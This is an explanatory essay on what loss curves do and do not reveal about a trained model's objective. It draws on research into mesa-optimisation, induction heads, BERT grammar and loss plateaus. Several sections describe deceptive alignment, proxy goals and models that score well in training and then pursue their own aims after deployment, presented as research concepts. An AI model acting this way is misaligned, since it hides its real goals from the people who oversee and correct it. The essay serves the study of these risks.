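# What training loss reveals about the objective a trained model is optimising

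## What is a loss curve, and what would it mean for a model to have its own objective?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, engineers choose a way to score its outputs, run it on examples, and use a program to adjust the parameters in small steps so that the score improves. A score is called a loss if lower is better, and a loss curve is a graph of the loss against the number of training steps. Many loss curves fall fast at first and then more slowly. Some stay almost flat for a long stretch (a plateau) and then fall steeply (a sudden drop).

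A sudden drop in loss might suggest that something has changed inside the model, perhaps that it has learned a rule or acquired an aim. AI safety researchers care especially about aims, because a model with its own aim might score well throughout training and then act on that aim in ways nobody wanted after deployment. Whether a loss curve could be evidence of such an aim depends on what loss measures and what it could mean for software to have its own aim.

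### How training produces the curve

The standard training method is gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a new batch of examples. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that loss, and moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes three stages of training for large language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning continues this training on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning or a related method makes the preferred kind more likely. Any further training of a pretrained model on new data is called fine-tuning.

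The loss in pretraining is cross-entropy. At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.25 on the correct token costs −ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit when the logarithm is the natural one). Full certainty in the correct token costs nothing, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The training program averages these costs over the T positions in the batch:

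loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(correct token at position t)

Perplexity expresses the same loss on another scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 1.39 nats is therefore a perplexity of 4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among four tokens. Jurafsky and Martin caution against comparing the perplexities of models that split text into tokens in very different ways.

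Averaging the loss over tokens discards information about how well a model predicts each one. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of three correct tokens, and another assigns them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Both have an average loss of 1.39 nats, so they would be at the same height on a loss curve, even though the second model is better at the first token and worse at the third.

Researchers also track validation loss, which is the loss on examples held back from training. A model that memorises its training examples can have a low training loss and a high validation loss. This gap mostly disappears when every step uses fresh data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) explains that the training loss then closely approximates the loss over the training distribution, the population from which the examples come. Validation examples normally come from the same population, so a low validation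 loss does not guarantee a low loss on other kinds of input.

A loss curve records one number per training step. To see what else changed, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from particular moments in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released about 7,000 of them, from 45 training runs of small language models at five sizes. A researcher who notices a drop in the loss can compare the checkpoints from just before and just after it.

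### Reward, return and regret

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model's actions a numerical score, called the reward, instead of supplying a correct answer. The model is usually an agent acting in some environment. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns each action a probability given what the agent observes.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, set out the standard definitions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it took to arrive. The expected return R(w) is the average return of the policy with parameters w. Regret is how far that falls short of the best achievable:

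G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Say a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and γ is 0.9. A policy that gets there on the third move has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. One that gets there on the fifth has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If three moves is the shortest route, the slower policy has a regret of 0.14. Lowering regret is the same as raising return, so a regret curve falls like a loss curve and can have its own plateaus and drops. Computing regret requires knowing the best possible return, which researchers seldom know outside small artificial worlds.

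### What "the model optimises X" can mean

People say that a language model optimises next-token prediction, or that a game-playing agent optimises its score. They can mean three different things by this, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Saying that a model optimises X may mean that X is the training objective, the quantity that training changes the parameters to improve. Anyone with the training code can check this. It is a fact about the training process, and every trained model, including a spam filter, has an objective in this sense. Once training is over, the network can turn inputs into outputs without anything computing the loss or the reward.

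Saying that a model has objective X may mean that X is its behavioural objective, a goal that describes well what the model does across situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, that is, a perfect method for inferring a goal from behaviour. The paper points out that even a brick has a behavioural objective by this definition, because every object is optimal for the objective "1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". A behavioural objective is worth stating only when it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour and predicts what the system will do next.

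Or it may mean that X is a represented objective, a goal encoded inside the model that the model's computation uses to choose outputs. This is a claim about mechanism, and behaviour cannot establish it. Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show why. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but its designer did all the optimising, and the cap runs no search for ways to hold water.

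Their other illustration is evolution, which they offer only as an analogy. Roughly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes. Human brains pursue goals, but spreading genes usually isn't one of them. People who decide not to have children are acting on their own goals, against what evolution selected for.

Behavioural and represented objectives both have sceptics. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze has the goal of eating that particular cheese, eating any cheese, or staving off hunger. They ask how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. They find the same difficulty in methods that look inside the system, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

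That conclusion seems too strong for the purpose here. An experimenter can still swap the cheese and watch where the mouse goes, even if the boundary between "this cheese" and "any cheese" is vague. But the objection does count against assuming that a model must have exactly one objective, described at one level of detail.

Behavioural evidence about a model's goal can be messy. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to navigate grid mazes to a goal square. One set of mazes also contained a key that opened nothing. In these mazes, the model reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. "Its goal is to reach the goal square" therefore describes the model's behaviour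 well, but not completely.

Arghal and colleagues hold that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and they give two reasons why behaviour alone is not enough. An agent may fail because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so currently serves that goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalise part of this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from behavioural data alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides what the agent does.

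### Models that search: mesa-optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues were mostly concerned with represented objectives that guide a search. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings. They call it the base optimiser, and the training objective the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective its search uses to score options is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. A network can also represent an objective without searching. For example, it might encode where the cheese is and have a trained reflex for moving closer.

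Why would training ever produce a searcher? The paper's answer is that search copes well with variety. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few fixed rules. For a varied environment, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let there be N situations, each needing its own policy, and let training have a budget P of optimisation to spend. Spent entirely on ready-made responses, the budget gives each situation P/N. Alternatively, training can spend a part f(x) on building a model that does an amount x of optimising for itself every time it runs, and then each situation gets

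(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose f(x) = 10x. With five situations, each unit of x removes two units of tuning per situation and adds one unit of search, so search isn't worthwhile. With a hundred situations, it removes only a tenth of a unit of tuning per situation and still adds one unit of search. The model suggests that search is worthwhile in varied environments, but it doesn't address whether gradient descent, which moves in small steps, could reach it.

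*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) says to expect mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then. Clear cases are still few, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies both a planning process and a learned value function inside a network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Why equal loss leaves the objective open

Now to what a loss can show about any of this. The argument that it shows little goes in four steps.

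1. The training loss is an average over the training distribution. An input that never occurs there adds nothing to it.
2. For an input that does occur, the contribution depends on the model's output, however the model arrived at that output.
3. So two models that give the same outputs on all training inputs have the same loss.
4. Two models can give the same outputs on all training inputs while having different objectives, which lead to different outputs elsewhere.

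An observer therefore cannot tell from the value of the loss which of the two models training has produced. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which Hubinger and colleagues support with a maze example. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and in training every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned the first goal goes to the doors, while an agent that learned the second goes to the red objects. "Something red" is a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Experimenters have since trained agents that go wrong in much this way. The same reasoning applies to a model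 with no represented objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger pointed out that you cannot tell from training behaviour whether a model searches for good actions or has a bundle of heuristics that produces the same actions.

One might object that real training data is too broad for this. Web text contains nearly everything, so perhaps no input has a probability of exactly zero, and two models with different aims must differ somewhere in the data. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) answers both versions of the problem for language models.

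To study inputs with zero probability, they trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. When they gave the model openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", it still made the counts match 43.7% of the time. They then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, which pushed one model towards matched counts on such openings and the other away from them. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they matched the counts on these openings.

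For inputs that are merely very rare, they proved a result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a distribution of text (of a certain simplified kind) has this ability, then for any margin, however small, and for long enough prompts, there is another distribution within that margin of the first that lacks it. This is possible because rare inputs add so little to the average. If a kind of input turns up once in a million tokens and a model does 5 nats worse on it, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve.

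Ordinary training produces such differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

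Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The final losses were all within 5% of one another. After identical fine-tuning on a new task with cities from the same region, accuracy on combinations of cities from different regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Loss was somewhat predictive of generalisation, with a correlation of −0.41, but only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well.

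The BERT copies and the city models differ in which rule or internal map they learned, and neither experiment suggests that the models want anything. The experiments are still relevant because the same logic applies to objectives, and because they show that what step 4 describes happens in practice.

Hubinger argues in the AXRP interview that engineers can't escape this problem by training on whatever the model will meet in use, because the world keeps changing (the date advances, if nothing else) and even a model in continuous training has to act on each new input before anyone can correct it. More training supplies more corrections, but a correction comes too late if the model's first action on a new input is harmful enough.

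### What the argument does not rule out

The underdetermination argument is sound, but low loss still excludes some hypotheses about a model's objective. An agent that headed for blue objects would do badly in mazes with red doors, which would raise its regret. The exception is a model that understands it is in training and performs well for the sake of a later goal, a case Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

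The argument is also about the *value* of the loss at a single moment. Two models with identical outputs can have different parameters, and therefore different gradients. The same next batch will then change them differently, and their losses can diverge. Yang and Park show how much internal structure can matter for later learning. They took two models that generalised badly and trained them to imitate the outputs of a good one. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of both stayed at about 0.07. When they instead trained the same two models to copy the good model's internal representation of the cities, and continued this training during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. What a model learns next depends on its internal structure, so a record of its learning might carry traces of that structure.

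The whole curve also matters because it gives some record of how training arrived at a particular model. When many possible models fit the training data equally well, Hubinger says in the interview, the inductive biases of training determine which one comes out. These biases are the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others. They act throughout training, affecting what the network learns first and what it builds on that. But a loss curve has only one number for each step. A plateau followed by a drop might mark one recognisable kind of internal change, or many unrelated changes might produce the same curve. The four steps above are not enough to distinguish these possibilities; that takes experiments that examine the inside of the network before and after the drop.

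## What has a model learned when its loss suddenly drops?

In several cases, researchers have examined a network before and after a sudden drop in loss and found that a new mechanism had formed. Some also blocked the mechanism or made it form earlier in new training runs, to test whether the new ability would also be blocked or appear earlier.

### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT from scratch. BERT is trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens in a text from the words on both sides. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

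Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in BERT's attention heads. Each of BERT's layers has several heads. For each word, a head gives every word in the text a weight, and passes on information from those words in proportion to their weights. Some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly", which describes it, and another might link "nests" to "builds", the verb it is the object of. To measure this, the researchers guessed each word's grammatical parent from the strongest attention link, using the best head for each type of relation, and counted how often the guess was right.

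A separate test, called BLiMP, measured grammatical ability. It has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, and only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. The model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would score 0.5.

Both measures changed abruptly during the drop, one after the other. For a measure f, Chen and colleagues define the onset of a change as the step t at which the slope increases most, which is where this quantity is largest for a fixed interval Δ:

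[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The single drop in the loss curve covered at least two separate changes. Attention to grammatical neighbours jumped first and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and during this second part of the drop the BLiMP scores began to rise steeply.

The order suggests that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible. But Chen and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with more grammatical attention had neither a lower loss nor better BLiMP scores. The pattern might have been a useless by-product of training.

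To find out, they trained BERT with an extra term in its loss, called a regulariser:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words x and y, and γ is the strongest attention that any head pays between them. If λ is positive, such attention raises the loss, so gradient descent suppresses it. If λ is negative, gradient descent promotes it. In another set of runs they applied the suppression only at the start and then set λ to zero. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

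| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone (baseline) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

(GLUE is an average score on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.)

When the attention pattern was suppressed throughout training, the steep rise in BLiMP scores did not occur. This is good evidence that BERT normally needs the pattern to acquire the harder parts of grammar. The table also shows that loss tracks this ability poorly. The model with promoted attention has the highest loss of the four, yet it judges grammar as well as the baseline and better than the model with suppressed attention.

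The suppressed model's loss also dropped suddenly, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had learned some other way of using context, which normally competes with grammatical attention. When they lifted the suppression well before step 6,000, grammatical attention appeared earlier and more strongly than in the baseline. After long suppression, grammatical attention never increased suddenly. So a model with the same architecture and training text can have a sudden drop in loss with or without learning grammatical attention. The briefly suppressed model's slightly lower loss (1.75 against the baseline's 1.77) was statistically significant at 100,000 steps but not after longer training.

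### Why it helps to intervene during training

Two changes happening at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other, since much else in a network changes over the same 10,000 steps. A common next step is ablation, which means disabling part of a finished model to see what it can no longer do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this shows only that the finished model needs the part, not that the ability developed because the part formed.

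Removing a structure from a trained network can do damage even if the structure has lost its use, because other parts have become entangled with it. Chen and colleagues compare such a structure to the human tailbone. If the structure never forms during training, nothing comes to depend on it, and the network has all of training to find another route to the same ability. If the ability still fails to appear, the case for a causal link between the structure and the ability is much stronger.

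The penalty might still have disturbed something else that accompanies grammatical attention. Chen and colleagues accept this, but note that whenever they shifted the onset of the attention pattern, the onset of grammatical ability followed. Whatever the penalty acted on must at least be closely tied to that pattern.

### Induction heads

The best-studied mechanism behind a drop is one for completing repeated patterns. Consider the sequence

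A B C A B ?

where each letter is an arbitrary token. A model can predict C without knowing what any of the tokens mean, provided it can find the earlier B and copy what came after it. Transformers learn to do this in two steps.

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position that holds C now also carries the information "preceded by B".
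2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final B searches for a position marked "preceded by B". It finds the one that holds C and makes C more probable as the next token.

The second step needs the output of the first, so the circuit normally takes two layers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In that window, the loss curve had a small bump and the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th.

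They then changed the architecture so that the attention computation itself did the previous-token head's work, which made the circuit possible in a single layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use context this way, now did, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. Disabling induction heads in small trained models also removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence in 2022 was only correlational and fell well short of supporting the paper's boldest hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which some induction heads turn into a different kind of head that matters more when a prompt gives examples of a task.

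More recent experiments changed the timing of the transition by altering the training data rather than the architecture. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example contributed to the growth of induction heads in four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated the critical stretch of training with the most influential examples (at most 10% of the data) either deleted or duplicated. The heads developed later when these examples were deleted and earlier when they were duplicated, and in-context learning shifted with them. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random examples had no such effect.

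The influential examples were highly repetitive text, including XML, LaTeX code and strings of junk characters. Chen, Luo and Pan found them spread evenly through training rather than clustered just before the transition. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples in the window. Someone looking for the cause of such a drop would probably find nothing special in the last few batches before it.

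Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, moved the circuit from one model to another. They trained a donor model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English, then gave it a new tokenizer and new random input and output layers, which removed everything tied to its old vocabulary. After further training on 30 million words of different English text, its perplexity was 70.9. A model trained on the same text from random weights reached 88.4, a loss 0.22 nats higher.

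Almost all of this head start came from the induction circuit, a mechanism that contains no knowledge of English. When Fittschen and colleagues copied only the donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model, it gained 79% of the advantage. Copying the first layer with six randomly chosen heads gave 37%. When they randomised the circuit in the donor and kept everything else, only 6% of the advantage remained. They also built the circuit by hand in a random model, with no trained weights, and this model reached a perplexity of 70.5, slightly better than the donor's. The advantage shrank once the ordinary model had formed its own induction circuit, between about 15 and 30 million words.

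The circuit's location is a matter of chance. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random starting network three times, with different input and output layers, tokenizers and data orders, and the three trained models had no induction head in the same place. A drop in loss can show when a model acquired a function without showing which of its parts perform it.

### How little has to change

In very simple models, researchers can explain nearly everything that happens during the drop. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer that receives a list of labelled items, followed by one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. The network has 28D² parameters, where D is the number of values that represent an item, so it has 114,688 parameters when D = 64.

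They proved that training can move this network in only 19 independent directions, whatever the value of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the exact average over the data distribution, and that rotating the items, labels or position codes leaves this distribution unchanged. Under these conditions, 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, fully describe the state of the network at any step.

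In their experiments, only three of the 19 became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it. Another makes the final item attend to the label that attended to a matching item, and the third passes that label to the output. Together they form an induction circuit, and the loss drops as they grow. When Muşat and colleagues froze the other 16, the three grew in much the same way and the loss dropped slightly earlier. In this model, then, the loss drops because the circuit forms, and nothing else in the network contributes to the drop. Real language models meet none of the three assumptions exactly, so the result shows that a single circuit can cause a sudden drop, but not that every drop happens this way.

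Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a case in which the height of the loss curve is informative. Their two-layer transformer predicts sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each state's probability depends only on the previous state. This task has few sensible strategies. A model can predict the next state from how often each state has occurred so far, or from how often each has followed the current state. It can also memorise the chains used in training and identify which one produced the sequence. Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss for each strategy.

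With many different chains in the training data, the model's loss first settled at the level that matches predictions from simple frequencies. It then dropped abruptly to the level that matches predictions from the frequencies of pairs, just as an induction circuit formed. With few chains, the model memorised them instead, and it came to use pairs to identify a chain only gradually. With an intermediate number of chains, the loss still dropped abruptly at first, but the model then abandoned the more general method and slowly reached its lowest training loss by memorising the chains, while its predictions for new chains got worse.

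Gibson and colleagues could infer the model's strategy from the height of a plateau because they could list the candidate strategies and calculate their losses in advance. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Even in this small setting, the researchers confirmed their inference by comparing the model's predictions with each strategy's, measuring its attention patterns, and cutting connections one at a time to trace the circuits.

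### Predicting when induction heads form

If the same mechanism forms in run after run, its timing should be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per batch (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C), and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear:

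N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26, or about 570,000

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 46 million tokens. Quadrupling the number of sequences per batch multiplies that figure by 2.4 but takes 40% fewer steps, because each step covers more text. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

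Induction heads also depend on the training data. They were weaker in models whose training text contained few repeated word pairs, and they never formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer.

Aoyama and colleagues found that longer sequences reduce the number of training steps needed. This seems to conflict with Muşat and colleagues' proof that, in their model, the training time needed grows with the square of the context length. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In the item-and-label task, the model makes one scored prediction per sequence, so a longer list only adds distractors. In ordinary text, the model makes a scored prediction at every position, and a longer passage contains more repetition to learn from.

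### Attention sinks and larger models

Like induction heads, the attention pattern called an attention sink can appear abruptly. A head with this pattern puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In many trained language models, a large share of the heads do this. Both patterns might be part of one early reorganisation of the network.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, checked this in checkpoints of three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMo 1B had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 264 billion for half of all its heads to become sinks. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same text but activates only some of its parameters for each token, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. Pythia 1B had both induction heads and its first sinks by about 6 billion tokens,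 but sinks did not make up more than half of its heads until the end of training, at 300 billion.

The sinks also spread at different speeds. In OLMo, their share of heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but in OLMoE and Pythia it rose gradually. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same text, so the architecture seems to affect how abrupt the change is.

These dates are rough. The first public OLMoE checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier. The two OLMo checkpoints on either side of the jump are 147 billion tokens apart, so a change that looks sudden could have been fairly slow. But even on the least favourable reading of the checkpoints, the sinks in both OLMo models took at least five times as many tokens to reach half of all heads as the induction heads took to form.

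Xu also found that a circuit can persist after the heads that compose it change. Of all the heads that were induction heads either at formation or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end. A researcher who identifies a mechanism when it forms therefore cannot assume that the same parts still carry it out in the finished model.

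### Rules learned in sequence

Some drops happen when a model learns a rule that several tasks depend on. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) invented a language in which a grammar fixes the order of parts of speech and further constraints fix which actions and properties each thing can have. For example, a man can walk and be tall, but a telephone can't. They trained a small transformer to write sentences in this language, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

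The model was producing mostly grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, just as its grammar reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, going from almost no correct combinations to almost all correct. The loss on all three tasks dropped at the same time. Shortly afterwards, the model also became much better at unscrambling sentences and building them from given words. It learned which adjectives fit which things much later, with a drop in loss so small that the researchers had to enlarge the graph to show it.

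Lubana and colleagues explain the late stage using percolation theory, which studies how scattered points join up as links are added at random. In their account, each thing and each property is a point, and a link joins each pair that occurs together in the training data. If "man" occurs with both "walks" and "tall", and "lawyer" occurs only with "tall", a chain of links runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walks". The model can use this chain to treat "lawyer" and "walks" as a valid pair, even though they never occur together in the training data.

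With few links, the points form many small clusters and most such inferences are impossible. Near a critical number of links, the clusters merge into one large cluster. That number is about √(E × K) for E things and K properties. With 90 things and 1,800 properties, it is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. The theory predicts that more properties should delay the transition. When the researchers added descriptive properties, the late stage came later, but the model learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together at almost the same time as before.

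Lubana and colleagues' evidence differs from that of the BERT and induction-head experiments. They mostly tracked which rules the model's sentences obeyed, and did not block a particular circuit. They can therefore say which rule the model had learned at the drop, but much less about how it applied that rule.

### Could a drop be an accident of the settings?

Chen and colleagues raise an objection to their own BERT study. Other researchers had suggested that abrupt transitions may come mainly from poor hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each step). Bad settings can make training unstable, and the transitions might disappear with a better architecture and optimiser.

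Repeated runs help show whether a drop is a chance disturbance, which should come at different points with different seeds. In BERT, the drop came at the same point in all three runs. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds each and found little variation in when induction heads formed. Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds.

But runs that differ only in their seed have the same settings, so they cannot show that the drop would still occur with better settings. The evidence on timing suggests that settings matter a great deal. Batch size and sequence length determine when induction heads form, and the change to OLMoE's architecture seems to have made sinks spread gradually. When a drop occurs and how steep it is therefore depend on the training set-up as well as the model.

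Nor does a steep drop require a steep change in any single part. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads slowly became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition in the model as a whole. (The reverse also happens, and an abrupt change in one ability can leave a smooth overall loss.)

The interventions are a better defence against the objection than the repeated seeds. If researchers can delay an ability by suppressing one attention pattern, or transfer a fall in loss by transplanting six heads and a layer, they have found something the model learned, even if other settings would have spread the learning over a longer time.

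### From a new mechanism to a new objective

Each of these drops came with a new mechanism or ability, and the best of the experiments show that the drop depended on it. None of the studies tested whether the model had acquired a goal. In the ordinary runs, the training objective was the same before and after the drop. BERT, for example, was trained to predict hidden words throughout, and between steps 20,000 and 30,000 it learned a better way to do so.

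An induction circuit continues repeated patterns by matching and copying. It does not compare possible outputs by how well they serve some end, so it gives no reason to think that the model has a represented objective. Continuing repeated patterns might still count as a behavioural objective, since that description is short and predicts what the circuit does on tokens not seen in training.

Olsson and colleagues see a possible connection with mesa-optimisation. A model that learns from its context can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed, and they suggest that a hidden search for good outputs could one day work this way. They leave open whether this already happens.

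The training objective changed in only one kind of run, the BERT models with brief suppression. Their objective included a penalty on grammatical attention for 3,000 steps, after which the penalty was removed. At step 100,000, their prediction loss was 1.75, compared with 1.77 for the models whose objective never changed.

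## What can a model be learning while its loss is flat or falls smoothly?

Sudden drops take up only a small part of most training runs, and the loss is otherwise flat or falls smoothly. A model can keep learning while its loss is flat, and a model whose loss falls smoothly may not be getting gradually better at everything. Researchers have found cases of both by looking inside the network, or at particular examples, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

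### The height of a plateau

The height of a plateau does carry some information. Suppose a text contains only two tokens, X and Y, which are equally common, and each token repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. A model that knows only how common the tokens are gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that uses the previous token gives a repeat a probability of 0.9, and its loss is

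−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325

If the loss stays at 0.693 for a while and then drops to 0.325, the model may have learned frequencies first and pairs second, as some of Gibson and colleagues' transformers did on Markov chains. But a model that has learned nothing and guesses at random also has a loss of 0.693. A loss of 0.325 doesn't identify a mechanism either. It is the lowest average loss possible on this text, and a model could reach it with an attention head that copies the previous token, a stored table of two rules, or any other method that produces the same probabilities.

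Loss values in between reveal even less about what the model has learned. A model that uses only the token two places back can predict the next token with a probability of 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 for two repeats, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two switches), which gives a loss of 0.471. A model that uses the previous token, as it should, but gives a repeat a probability of only 0.67 has the same loss. The loss therefore narrows down how well the model predicts, but doesn't determine its mechanism or any goal it may have.

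Real language models also learn word frequencies before longer patterns. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave to a word with probabilities calculated from counts of one- to five-word sequences in its training data. Early in training, the models' predictions most resembled single-word frequencies. Later, they resembled the statistics of longer and longer sequences and moved away from those of shorter ones.

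Michaelov and colleagues also trained a transformer and two architectures without attention heads, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93. Models that work quite differently inside can therefore make similar predictions, and so have similar losses, at the same point in training.

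### Attention that improves before the loss does

Researchers can follow what changes during a plateau in small transformers. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) mainly used a task called moving-window sum. The model receives 16 numbers and has to copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For an input that starts 5, 9, 14, the answer starts 5, 14, 6. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn this perfectly. Its loss first plateaus and then falls steeply.

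During the plateau, the model had already learned the easy part, copying the first number. It filled most of the remaining positions by repeating itself. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next output. Its internal vectors for different output positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction).

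This model looked stuck from its outputs, but Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of its attention that went to the numbers it needed for each sum. This share rose gradually over training from near 0 to about 0.8, with a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed.

They then intervened to test whether attention was what delayed learning. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the model learned the task sooner and its internal vectors never became so parallel. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. They also put parts of a trained model into new models. With the trained attention weights and embeddings, the rest of the network learned the task without a significant plateau. With only the trained embeddings and output layer, or only the trained feed-forward layer (the part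 that processes each position separately), the plateau remained. These results are good evidence that the model was slowly learning where to attend, and that the loss fell once it had.

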